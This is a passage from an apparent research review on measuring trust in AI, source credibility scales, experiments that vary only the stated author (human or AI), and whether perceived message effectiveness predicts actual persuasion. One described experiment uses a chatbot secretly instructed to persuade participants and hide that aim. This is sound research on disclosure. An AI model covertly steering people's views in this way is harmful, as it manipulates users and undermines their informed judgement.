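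It is also debatable whether the 0.6 points are a bias. McCroskey and Teven count goodwill as part of credibility, so for them a source that seems not to care about the listener is less credible, and a lower goodwill rating is a finding. Someone who only wants to know whether people believe what the source tells them would call the 0.6 points an error. Statistical analysis can show where the items differ, but researchers have to define credibility before they can interpret the difference.

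### Trust and distrust in the old checklist

Scharowski and Brühlmann carried out one of the most thorough tests of an old scale on AI, a preregistered study with 1,485 American participants. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and saw one system work well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and the bad one gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants filled in the trust checklist with "the AI" in place of "the system".

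A model with all twelve items on a single factor missed the cut-off on every fit index (CFI 0.887, RMSEA 0.157, SRMR 0.085). When the researchers gave the five distrust items their own factor, CFI rose to an acceptable 0.952 and SRMR fell to an acceptable 0.051, but RMSEA fell only to 0.103. Two factors therefore describe the ratings much better than one, but still imperfectly. An earlier version of the paper, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), was more critical of the checklist and found its quality "somewhat acceptable" only after removing some items. It also found that the eight-item Trust Scale for the AI Context, which other researchers had assembled from older questionnaires, performed well.

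In the factor analysis in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, the item "I am wary of the system" loaded about equally on both factors (0.40 and 0.48). In a second sample of 270 people, the model fitted better with this item on the distrust factor.

Scharowski and Brühlmann also have theoretical reasons for separating trust from distrust. Some theorists associate trust with calm confidence and distrust with fear or suspicion, and think a person can feel both at once. Distrust is also the right response to a system that does not work, so researchers who want to know whether a warning succeeded should measure it. According to a review that Scharowski and Brühlmann cite, only 6% of papers on human–AI interaction measured distrust. In their own data, trust had a moderate positive relationship with positive emotions, while distrust had only a weak negative one. If distrust were simply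 the opposite of trust, the two relationships should have been equally strong.

The evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes is weaker than it looks, because all the trust items are favourable to the AI and all the distrust items are unfavourable. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, and others dislike endorsing harsh statements. Either tendency would make the unfavourable items group together even if trust and distrust were a single attitude. Results from the emotion questionnaire can't rule this out, because its words also divide into positive and negative.

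The average scores provide little evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes either. Average trust was 2.57 points lower for the bad chatbot than for the good one, and average distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. A researcher with only one of the two scores would have reached the same conclusion about each system. An experiment that raised trust without changing distrust would provide better evidence. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, suggest that citing sources might reduce distrust without increasing trust, but they did not test this.

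Even if trust and distrust are a single attitude, there is a practical reason to score them separately. If distrust scores were the exact opposite of trust scores, the good chatbot's trust score of 4.57 on a seven-point scale would correspond to a distrust score of 3.43, but its actual distrust score was 2.31. The other three distrust averages were also about a point lower than the trust scores would predict. Reverse-scoring the distrust items and averaging them with the rest would therefore raise the good chatbot's score from 4.57 to about 5.04. This may partly explain the favourable bias that Gutzwiller and colleagues found in the checklist.

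### Three items instead of twelve

Twelve items are too many to ask repeatedly during a conversation, so *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-item version covering people's confidence in the assistant, how reliable they find it and whether they can trust it. The researchers selected items that correlated well with the rest of the checklist and with people's stated intention to use the system. They then gave either the long or the short version to 182 new participants, who had read about a virtual assistant that recommended a good or a bad phone plan. The assistant that recommended the good plan scored 1.6 standard deviations higher than the other on the long version and 2.1 higher on the short one. The two versions predicted stated intentions about equally well.

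Another 180 people read about an assistant that either ranked phone plans by quality or put sponsored plans first without saying so. Scores on the short version differed between the two descriptions, although none of its items mentions integrity. But a researcher could not tell from a lower score whether users thought the assistant was incompetent or thought someone had paid for its recommendations.

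The short version also has no distrust items. Its alpha was 0.97, which for three items implies an average inter-item correlation of about 0.92, so respondents are more or less answering one question three times. The repetition does little harm because three items take only a few seconds. The short version is fine for tracking whether general confidence goes up or down, but it leaves out too much to measure anything more specific.

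### Scales written for AI

Researchers who write a new scale can leave out questions that make little sense for a chatbot. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues wrote one item for each of eight qualities from TrustLLM, a framework for the technical testing of language models. Respondents rate from 0 to 10 how far they trust the model they use most to do things like "provide unbiased and fair responses". The items cover truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with the law. Compliance with the law replaced "machine ethics" because the researchers could not word an item on machine ethics that respondents could judge reliably.

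The researchers tested the eight-item scale, PT-LLM-8, on 752 British users with an average age of about 29, all of whom used a language model almost daily or relied on one heavily. They explored the ratings from half the sample and checked the result on the other half. A single factor fitted reasonably well (CFI 0.96, RMSEA 0.09) once they allowed for some extra overlap between items. Users therefore seem to form one general impression of eight qualities that engineers test separately. That makes sense, because most users can't see how a company handles their data or check an answer against the law, and may instead judge by how much they like the product. The total score doesn't show differences between items, though. Performing well across topics averaged 7.9, while secure handling of personal data averaged only 5.9.

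To validate the scale, Yankouskaya and colleagues compared its scores with self-esteem, self-efficacy and personality, and with people's reports of how often and how competently they used their model and how useful they found it. All of these measures are self-reports. Researchers could also compare users' ratings of a model's truthfulness with TrustLLM's benchmark results, which cover sixteen models, and this would be a much more informative test than a correlation with self-esteem.

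TAIGHA, the health advice scale by Kopka and colleagues, is narrower. It has five trust items, such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and five distrust items, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks". These items would suit the driver with hay fever because they concern the advice and the driver's feelings about following it, rather than the adviser's character. A language model wrote the first 60 items. Software then removed duplicates and items that grouped inconsistently, which left 28. Ten experts rated these, their ratings were used to select the final ten, and thirty lay people checked the wording.

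For the main test, 385 people in the UK each read one of 27 symptom descriptions based on real cases and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then read AI-generated advice and chose again. Their ratings fitted two factors, trust and distrust, well (CFI 0.98, RMSEA 0.07), although the factors correlated at −0.84 and their items again differed in whether they were worded favourably. Trust scores correlated at 0.67 with the old checklist and hardly at all with unrelated measures, such as how easy the text was to read.

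Kopka and colleagues also looked at participants whose first choice differed from the AI's advice. Trust scores on the new scale correlated at 0.37 with whether these people switched, compared with 0.26 for the old checklist. The researchers conclude that a scale for a specific setting explains behaviour in that setting better. They may be right, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.22 to 0.50 and 0.10 to 0.40), so the advantage could easily be due to chance. A four-item short form did almost as well as the full scale, but it was tested on the same sample used to select its items.

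TAIGHA and PT-LLM-8 are meant to measure different things. Kopka and colleagues argue that most trust scales ask about the qualities of a system, which is perceived trustworthiness, when they should ask about a person's willingness to follow its advice. Yankouskaya and colleagues see a shortage of scales for perceived trustworthiness and set out to measure it, though each of their items begins with "I trust". Someone who thinks a model is accurate in general but is afraid to let it choose their medicine would correctly score high on PT-LLM-8 and low on TAIGHA.

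*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) keeps the word-pair format of the old credibility scales. Its 27 pairs form two factors, cognitive trust and emotional trust. The researchers varied both how much trust a situation should inspire and whether the grounds for it were emotional or cognitive. Emotional grounds had more effect on the emotional score, and cognitive grounds on the cognitive score. This is good evidence that the two factors are distinct, because the researchers set the grounds for trust themselves rather than inferring them from a correlation between two questionnaires.

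Studies of other scales suggest that people do not separate a machine's honesty from its goodwill. The Trust in AI Scale began with three parts (competence, integrity and benevolence) taken from theories of trust in people and technology, but its developers found only two factors. They called competence "functionality trust" and merged the other two into "human-like trust". *The persuasive power of large language models* compared both versions on new data and also discarded the three-part one. The scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) also combines benevolence and integrity into one factor, alongside factors for competence, emotional trust and perceived risk. McCroskey's separate totals for trustworthiness and goodwill may therefore measure a distinction that people don't make about chatbots. The two qualities might also merge in ratings of human speakers, so researchers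 would need to have the same people rate humans on the same items to know whether the pattern is specific to machines.

The credibility scale by Choi and colleagues has not reached this stage. They assigned six items to trustworthiness and nine to expertise. One of the expertise items, "convincing", is a standard item in scales of perceived message effectiveness (PME) and may measure persuasiveness instead. The 2024 machine heuristic scale is about machines in general. It can help explain why two people rate the same chatbot differently, but it does not measure how credible they find it.

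### The missing comparison between people and chatbots

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a credibility scale is invariant between human and AI sources. Anyone who uses average scores to claim that people find chatbots more or less credible than humans is therefore assuming equal intercepts without evidence.

The existing tests compare groups of raters. Yankouskaya and colleagues found PT-LLM-8 invariant across gender, which means that a man and a woman with the same opinion of a language model can be expected to give it the same score. This does not show that a language model and a pharmacist would get the same score from people who have the same opinion of both. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* tested its scale across gender and nationality and found it invariant across gender. Across nationalities, the loadings were equal, but the researchers had to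 let some of the intercepts differ. Comparing averages depends on equal intercepts, and these differed even though everyone was rating generative AI. More of them could easily differ if the target changed from a program to a person.

Prahl's *Mortal vs. Machine* makes a similar complaint about research on robots, that researchers usually use a scale built for either humans or automation, which makes their comparisons imprecise. Prahl proposes comparing humans and machines only on ability and value congruence (whether the source weighs trade-offs as the respondent would). Leaving out benevolence removes the items most likely to have unequal intercepts, but the remaining items might still have them. It also prevents a study from measuring whether people think a chatbot cares about them.

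Researchers could test this directly by showing everyone the same answer about antihistamines, telling half that a pharmacist wrote it and half that a chatbot did, and collecting ratings on McCroskey's eighteen word pairs. With several hundred people in each group, they could then test the three levels of measurement invariance in order. If only a few goodwill items had unequal intercepts, the researchers could let those intercepts differ and compare the two sources on the remaining items.

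### Old scales or new ones

The usual argument for an old scale is that it lets researchers compare their results with decades of earlier work. That comparison again depends on invariance, because earlier studies mostly had people rate humans or simple machines. Rewording the items weakens the comparison further. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items of a validated trust questionnaire, and even a new name for the system can affect how people perceive it.

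New scales tend to have items that make more sense for a chatbot, and they often fit the data better. RMSEA was 0.07 for TAIGHA and 0.103 for the two-factor checklist, although the participants and tasks were different. Good fit shows only that the items group as the researchers expected, whatever they measure. New scales also make studies harder to combine. A review cited in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* had counted thirty trust scales by 2021. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) describe the same dilemma in robot research, where a standard questionnaire has to suit many kinds of machine, but researchers also want to explore social qualities such as benevolence.

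For a study of health chatbots alone, TAIGHA is the better choice, since its items fit the situation and its developers checked it against what people did with the advice. For comparison with earlier work on automation, researchers can keep the trust checklist and report trust and distrust separately. Readers can still calculate the old combined score from the average trust score *T* and the average distrust score *D* as (7*T* + 5(8 − *D*))/12. Using an old and a new scale in the same survey is better still, but it won't make their scores interchangeable. TAIGHA's trust score and the checklist have a correlation of 0.67, so they share only about 45% of their variance, too little to convert one into the other.

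## Experiments that change only the stated author

In many experiments, everyone reads the same text and only the stated author differs, as in Hovland and Weiss's 1951 study. In most of the recent versions, the stated author is either a human expert or an AI system.

### What the design isolates

Suppose a random half of the drivers who read the hay fever answer think that a pharmacist wrote it, and the rest think that a chatbot did. The two groups should be alike apart from chance, so any larger difference in their responses comes from the label. If *Y*(*t*, *a*) is a reader's response to text *t* with stated author *a*, the experiment estimates

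$$E[Y(t, \text{AI})] - E[Y(t, \text{human})]$$

where *E* is the average over readers and *t* is the same in both terms.

In ordinary life, pharmacists and chatbots write different answers, but a label experiment keeps the text the same and changes only the stated author. It might therefore find no difference even if chatbots argued far better than people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) and *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) compared real human and AI speakers, whose words differed as well as their identities, so label experiments can neither confirm nor contradict their results.

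The choice of comparison for the AI label also matters. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked readers of an unlabelled message who had written it. Of these readers, 39% thought a human had, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Comparing an AI label with no label shows roughly what a labelling law would change, since human writing would presumably stay unlabelled. Comparing an AI label with a human label shows how people treat AI and human sources when both are identified.

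A label's effect on attitudes is easier to interpret than its effect on source credibility ratings. An attitude question such as "Do you support paying college athletes?" is the same question whoever wrote the argument for it, but credibility scales may lack measurement invariance, in which case "How competent is the nurse?" and "How competent is the chatbot?" are not the same question.

### Effects on ratings

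In one of the earlier tests, *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, Lim and Schmälzle (2023) collected 15 tweets against vaping and had Bloom, an open language model, write 15 more messages. They asked 142 young adults to rate all 30 on a perceived message effectiveness (PME) scale and rank them from best to worst. About half of the participants saw each message accurately labeled with its source. Without labels, the AI messages averaged 4.31 out of 5 and the tweets 4.18. With labels, the averages were 4.23 and 4.21. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount, but neither average changed significantly on its own, and the rankings did not change reliably.

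Labels may affect choices as well as ratings. Lim and Schmälzle suspected that ranking thirty messages was too tiring, so in a second study they asked 183 adults to pick the best five instead. Among people with moderately negative attitudes to AI, those who saw labels picked fewer AI messages.

Labels make more difference when the stated human author is a professional. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 Americans three conversations in which a fictional patient asks about eating eggs, chest discomfort or freezing her eggs. The adviser was described to a third of the participants as "Nurse Dobson", a licensed nurse who replied through an online portal, to another third as an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and to the rest as ChatGPT. Anyone who could not identify the adviser correctly had to leave the study.

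| Outcome | Scale | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence of the source | 1–7 | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source | 1–7 | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |
| Credibility of the advice | 1–5 | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should take it | 1–4 | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |

(The last two rows cover the eggs and chest discomfort conversations only.) The human nurse scored higher than both AI sources on every outcome, and medical training gave the "AI nurse" no significant advantage over ChatGPT. The gap between the human nurse and the "AI nurse" is 13% of the scale's range for competence, 10% for the credibility of the advice and 5% for whether the patient should take it. The label seems to matter less as the question moves from the adviser to what the patient should do, though percentages of different scales are only roughly comparable.

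On the benevolence scale, people rate whether the source is trustworthy, unbiased, and likely to tell the whole story and separate fact from fiction, so the scale is closer to McCroskey's trustworthiness than to his goodwill. Its alpha was only 0.66. The nurse's higher score is therefore poor evidence that people think she cares more.

Landrum and colleagues also varied the advice. Some participants read advice that most people would expect, such as cutting saturated fat to lower cholesterol. Others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as eating full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates. Surprising advice scored 0.34 points lower for credibility, about the same as the label's effect, and 0.28 points lower on whether the patient should follow it, a larger effect than the label's. Credibility fell more for chest discomfort (0.48 points) than for diet (0.20). Participants rated accurate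 advice as less credible because it was unfamiliar, which is another reason not to use credibility ratings as a measure of truth.

Participants who were more sceptical of medicine had a weaker preference for the human nurse. They rated the "AI nurse" as more competent than other participants did (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse, if anything, as slightly less so. Because a label experiment measures the difference between two sources, the result depends as much on people's opinion of nurses as on their opinion of AI.

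An experiment in Germany found a similar preference for the human expert. 1,059 adults read an answer about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed to either a chatbot called "ChatAI" or "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". On seven-point scales, they rated the professor's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They rated the information at 5.38 when it was attributed to the professor and 4.96 when it was attributed to the chatbot. The researchers had predicted the opposite because of the machine heuristic, but participants also considered the scientist more objective. In a companion experiment with 508 people, a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown made no meaningful difference to ratings. More than half of the participants failed a check of whether they had noticed the warning, but excluding them did not change the result.

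### When an average hides the effect

Labeling content as AI-generated can raise some credibility ratings and lower others. In an experiment in China, 433 people read eight short health posts, four accurate and four misleading. GPT-4 had written all of them, and randomly selected posts carried a red label saying so. The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of misleading ones. It therefore narrowed the credibility gap between accurate and misleading posts, an effect that averaging the ratings of all eight might have hidden.

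The researchers suggest that the label made false claims seem objective and took human authority away from true ones. A simpler explanation is that it made readers less sure of their judgement. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that readers scored above 3.5 in a pretest and misleading posts that they scored between 1.5 and 2.5. Less certain readers would give scores closer to the middle of the scale, which would lower the scores of the accurate posts and raise those of the misleading ones.

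Labels may have a similar effect on judgements of people who write with AI's help. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants imagined messages that apologised or blamed someone, with or without an AI label, and judged how strongly each suggested that the sender was warm or cold. They seemed to treat labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. If so, a label should make an apologetic sender seem less warm and an accusing one less cold, and a study that combined the two kinds of message would understate the label's effect.

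In *Know Your Author* (2026), 254 people read a very short story with a human label, an AI label or no author line. The label had no reliable effect on how creative, original or enjoyable they found the story, but it did affect how much work they thought it had taken. The typical estimate was about two and a half hours for a human author and far less for an AI. Readers who assumed more effort enjoyed the story more, even among those who believed an AI had written it.

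A meta-analysis of consumer research pools 440 comparisons from 172 studies, with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded less favourably to AI by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.29). But the 95% prediction interval, where the true effect in a new study of the same kind should fall, runs from 1.20 standard deviations against AI to 0.78 in its favour. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, about a third of such comparisons would favour AI, so the average is a poor guide to any particular chatbot or question.

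Some of this variation depends on which humans AI was compared with. AI did 0.27 standard deviations worse than experts, but no worse than non-experts. The penalty has also shrunk, from 0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 to 0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. The most recent studies date from 2023, and many concern algorithms or services rather than written messages, so these figures should not be applied directly to today's chatbots.

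### Effects on attitudes

Ratings alone can't show whether a label changes actual message effectiveness (AME). Gallegos and colleagues tested this in July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. GPT-4o wrote one message in favour of each of four policies, including drug imports and salaries for college athletes, and the researchers corrected factual errors. Participants rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated their support again. The message either had no author label or was attributed to an "expert AI model" or a human policy expert.

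Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. The experiment had no control group that read nothing, so part of the rise could come from answering the same question twice, but that would affect all three groups alike. With the AI label, support rose 1.04 points less than with the human label and 0.11 points more than with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. Most people believed the labels, including 94.6% of those who saw the AI label.

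These results rule out a large effect, but not a modest one. The confidence interval for the AI label against the human label runs from a loss of 2.89 points, about 30% of the average rise, to a gain of 0.80. When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who did not believe their label, the estimated loss grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance. Older participants responded less to the AI label, by about 3 points. The evidence against a large effect is stronger when the AI label is compared with no label, where the greatest plausible loss is 1.73 points.

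Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people have firm views on, so that the messages could change readers' opinions. They also note that the AI messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which may persuade people regardless of who presents them. An authorship label might matter more for a message that depends on personal experience.

Labels on a conversation partner have also had little effect on persuasion in some experiments. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 Americans debated government surveillance or social media with a chatbot that argued against their position. Half believed that an American company had developed it and half that a Chinese company had, but everyone talked to GPT-4o. Attitudes moved towards the chatbot's side by about 10 points out of 100, and neither the size of the shift nor participants' arguments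 in the transcripts differed reliably between the two groups.

Before the conversation, participants scored the supposedly Chinese chatbot 0.26 standard deviations lower on human-like trust, which covers benevolence and integrity, but they considered the two chatbots equally competent. It looks as though people can doubt a chatbot's intentions and still accept its arguments. However, the equivalence test could rule out only attitude effects larger than 0.28 standard deviations, about the size of the difference in trust, though a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about twelve to one. The researchers did not measure human-like trust again after the conversation, so the doubt may have faded once people had talked to the chatbot.

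PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a similar result from conversations in which participants could mistake a language model for a person. Talking to the model reduced their belief in a conspiracy theory whether or not they recognised it as an AI, although those who recognised it wrote in slightly simpler language.

### Telling people about the intent

According to the theory of persuasion knowledge, which Friestad and Wright set out in 1994, people who recognise an attempt to persuade them, and the tactics behind it, examine the message more critically and resist it more. A label should therefore reduce persuasion if it alerts people to an aim they had not noticed. A label that says only "AI" may not have this effect, because it names the author but not the author's purpose.

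Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of disclosure. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before the European Union's AI Act began requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI. Each of 1,500 British adults discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot secretly instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence. A control group saw no disclosure. A second group saw an "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and a card that quoted the instructions, including the position the chatbot would defend and the order to hide its aim.

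Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group, 13.1 with the AI label, and 6.3 among people who had read the instructions. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a label effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible, and the results met that standard. This is stronger evidence that the label made little difference than a nonsignificant result alone would be. The label also had no meaningful effect on how warm or manipulative the chatbot seemed.

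Reading the instructions changed the ratings as well as the attitudes. Compared with the group that saw only the label, participants who read them scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge. They also found the conversation more manipulative, reported more arguing back and rated the chatbot 5 points colder out of 100, but they were not significantly angrier. These results fit the theory, but participants answered these questions after giving their final attitudes, so some may have reported resistance because they knew they had not changed their minds. The card also revealed several things at once, so the order to conceal the aim might have put people off more than the aim itself.

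The AI label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to one, and 29.5% of the control group wrongly remembered seeing a label. The experiment shows that confirming what people already know doesn't protect them, but it can't show what would happen if they had believed they were talking to a person.

Labelling an argument as AI-generated may even make people less wary of it. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read arguments against their own position. Those who believed an AI had generated the arguments were more open to them, more willing to share them and less hostile to the other side, though being more open does not necessarily mean they changed their minds. Tormala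 attributes the effect to a belief that AI is well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade anyone. If he is right, the label works by reducing persuasion knowledge, while the card used by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr worked by restoring it.

People do not always see AI as less biased than a human, however. Landrum and colleagues expected participants to see less political bias in the AI advisers than in the nurse, but participants did not. Most saw no political bias in any of the advisers, which left little room for a difference.

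### Arguing back

Conversations let participants voice their disagreement, which they can't do when they only read a message. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants chatted about matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. Some believed they were chatting with another participant, and others with an AI. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial position. Participants who believed they were chatting with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

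In their writing, people who thought they faced an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many described its opinions as fixed in advance or said it could not really hold any. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. Arguing also helps people hold on to their opinion, because each rebuttal makes them think of another reason for it.

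Further experiments support this explanation well because they directly changed people's reasons to argue. The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino and his co-author told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and also when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants received a single message that they could not reply to.

A person may give way to an AI because arguing seems pointless, without finding it honest or expert, and credibility scales have no items that would detect this. The same belief could even lower a credibility score while increasing persuasion, because someone who thinks that a chatbot merely repeats fixed opinions has good reason to rate it low for "genuine" and "understanding", and less reason to argue with it.

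It is unclear how general the effect is, since people in the conspiracy experiment changed their minds whether or not they recognised the AI. The topics may explain the difference. On a question of taste, people must supply many of their side's arguments themselves, so they lose a lot if they stop arguing. A conspiracy theory depends more on factual claims, and a partner with good evidence may be able to answer them even if the person argues back. Nobody has compared the two kinds of topic in one experiment, so this is only a guess.

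### Several scales for the same message

Separate experiments cannot easily show whether a label affects some measures more than others, because their texts and participants also differ. *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults*, by Alber, Askay and colleagues, avoided this problem by giving the same 500 people three kinds of scale. Everyone first watched a video in which an artificial voice described its addiction to flavoured vapes. Participants then read one of three statements about the narrator, or none, and filled in the scales. The speaker scale had twenty items, including seventeen of the eighteen favourable terms from McCroskey and Teven's scale.

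| Information about the narrator | Speaker rating | PME | Message credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | 3.25 | 3.51 | 4.03 |
| It is a human | 3.65 | 3.75 | 4.20 |
| It could be either | 3.35 | 3.71 | 4.07 |
| None | 3.60 | 3.79 | 4.19 |

All scores are out of 5. The AI group gave the lowest scores on all three scales, but only the speaker ratings differed significantly. The gap between the human and AI labels was about 0.43 standard deviations for the speaker ratings, and 0.24 and 0.20 for the other two scales. With roughly 125 people in each group, an experiment would usually miss effects as small as the last two, so these results don't show that the label left opinions of the message unchanged. The label probably affected the speaker ratings more, but it may have affected all three.

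Suggesting that the narrator might be an AI seems to have lowered speaker ratings almost as much as stating it. Labels on real websites could have a similar effect on unlabeled content if they made readers wonder whether it was AI-generated too. The story was also a personal account of vaping addiction, so the AI label implied that nobody had lived through the events. Readers who gave the narrator a low score for "genuine" may have been right to do so.

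Participants learned about the narrator only after the video, so the label could not have changed how closely they listened or whether they silently argued with the story. Alber and colleagues did not measure support for a ban on flavoured tobacco before and after. Their experiment compares three kinds of rating with one another, but not with persuasion.

### Why ratings and persuasion might differ

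Participants rated a stated AI author about half a standard deviation lower than a stated nurse or professor, but author labels barely changed attitudes to policies. Part of this gap comes from differences between the experiments. The health studies compared AI with a professional on a subject where most people can't check the answer and need to know whom to believe, whereas readers of a policy argument can weigh the reasons for themselves. The policy labels in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues also described both the AI and the human author as experts, which may have removed most of the difference between them.

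The gap is much smaller within experiments that measured both ratings and persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues found that the label had no significant effect on persuasion or on how accurate participants rated the message. In the British chatbot experiment, the AI label changed neither ratings nor attitudes, while revealing the instructions changed both. Only Liu and colleagues found that a label affected trust but not attitudes, which is similar to what Ibrahim and colleagues found for warning banners. Ratings and persuasion therefore sometimes change together.

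Another reason for caution is that some labels are poor tests of whether the author's identity matters. People may not notice a label, as many Germans did not notice the warning about data sources, or they may already know what it says. In the British experiment, 97.8% of those who saw the AI label remembered it, so only the second problem applies there.

Ratings may also reflect what people think of AI in general. In the German experiments, attitudes to chatbots predicted trust ratings far better than the warning did. Alber and colleagues found that speaker ratings were 0.40 points higher and PME ratings 0.43 points higher for each additional point on a five-point measure of positive attitudes to AI. Readers who liked AI were also more willing to recommend the supposedly AI-written short stories. Liu and colleagues found a difference in trust before participants had talked to the chatbot.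 If a rating mostly reflects an opinion that people held beforehand, it is a poor measure of how they respond to a particular argument.

Labels can affect behaviour too, though. In the consumer meta-analysis, AI did worse by 0.22 standard deviations on behavioural responses and by only 0.11 on beliefs and judgements, the opposite of what one would expect if labels affected only what people say. But many of the behavioural responses were apparently stated intentions. In the 67 results from actual behaviour, AI did worse by an average of 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

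Finally, labels might affect both ratings and attitudes, but by very different amounts. Suppose an AI label lowers source credibility by 0.5 standard deviations, as it did for the "AI nurse", and credibility affects attitude change with a standardised coefficient of 0.2. If the label works only through credibility, it should reduce attitude change by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations, or about 1.6 points in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. They estimated that attitude change was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, with a confidence interval that includes both a 1.6-point reduction and zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,600 people for each label, three times as many as Gallegos and colleagues had.

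## Ratings of persuasiveness compared with measured persuasion

Researchers collect ratings of perceived message effectiveness (PME) because actual message effectiveness (AME) is harder to measure. A few hundred people can rate ten draft leaflets in an afternoon, but finding out which leaflet changes the most minds requires a separate group of readers for each. Much of the research on the persuasiveness of language models relies on people's perceptions, according to *I understand your perspective* (2026). Communication researchers disagree about whether such ratings identify the more persuasive message, even when humans wrote all the messages.

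### Comparing people and comparing messages

James Dillard and two co-authors made the standard case for PME ratings in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007). They pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between people's PME ratings and their attitudes. They had raised this figure to allow for imprecise questionnaires (a correction for attenuation), so the raw correlation was lower. Seth Noar and three co-authors later pooled six studies that followed people after they rated messages about tobacco. The ratings correlated at 0.26 with intentions to quit and at 0.20 with quitting behaviour.

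In 2018, Daniel O'Keefe, a persuasion researcher at Northwestern University, reviewed 151 pairs of messages with measurements of both perceived message effectiveness (PME) and actual message effectiveness (AME). The message with the higher PME was more effective in 58% of pairs, which is not significantly better than chance. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 66%, so ratings may predict the more effective message somewhat better than chance or no better. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' PME and AME ranks was −0.05.

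Both sets of results can be right, because Dillard and Noar compared people and O'Keefe compared messages. A correlation across people shows whether those who rate a message highly also tend to have favourable attitudes. A planner choosing between messages needs to know whether the message with the higher average rating also has the larger average effect. O'Keefe argued in 2019 that the correlation across people cannot show this.

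His reasoning starts from the fact that correlations do not depend on averages. If every reader rated the antihistamine answer 10 points higher out of 100, its average rating would rise by 10, but the correlation between readers' ratings and their attitudes would stay the same. The correlation therefore cannot show what the answer's average rating is, or whether a rival answer would score higher.

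O'Keefe illustrated the consequence with invented scores for three messages, each read by four people.

| Message | PME scores | AME scores of the same people | Average PME | Average AME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 67 | 63 |
| B | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 63 | 67 |

Across the twelve people, PME and AME have a correlation of 0.96. But ranking the messages by average rating, from highest to lowest, gives A, B, C, and ranking them by average effect gives the reverse. A planner who relied on the ratings would therefore choose message A, the least effective of the three.

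Splitting the numerator of the correlation into two parts shows how this happens. If *x* is a person's PME score, *y* is the same person's AME score and *m* is the message,

$$\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)=\sum_m\sum_{i\in m}(x_i-\bar x_m)(y_i-\bar y_m)+\sum_m n_m(\bar x_m-\bar x)(\bar y_m-\bar y)$$

where *n* is the number of people who read each message. The first term on the right compares people who read the same message, and in the example it is 1,500. The second compares the message averages, and it is −32. The total is 1,468, so the differences between people completely hide the disagreement between the message averages.

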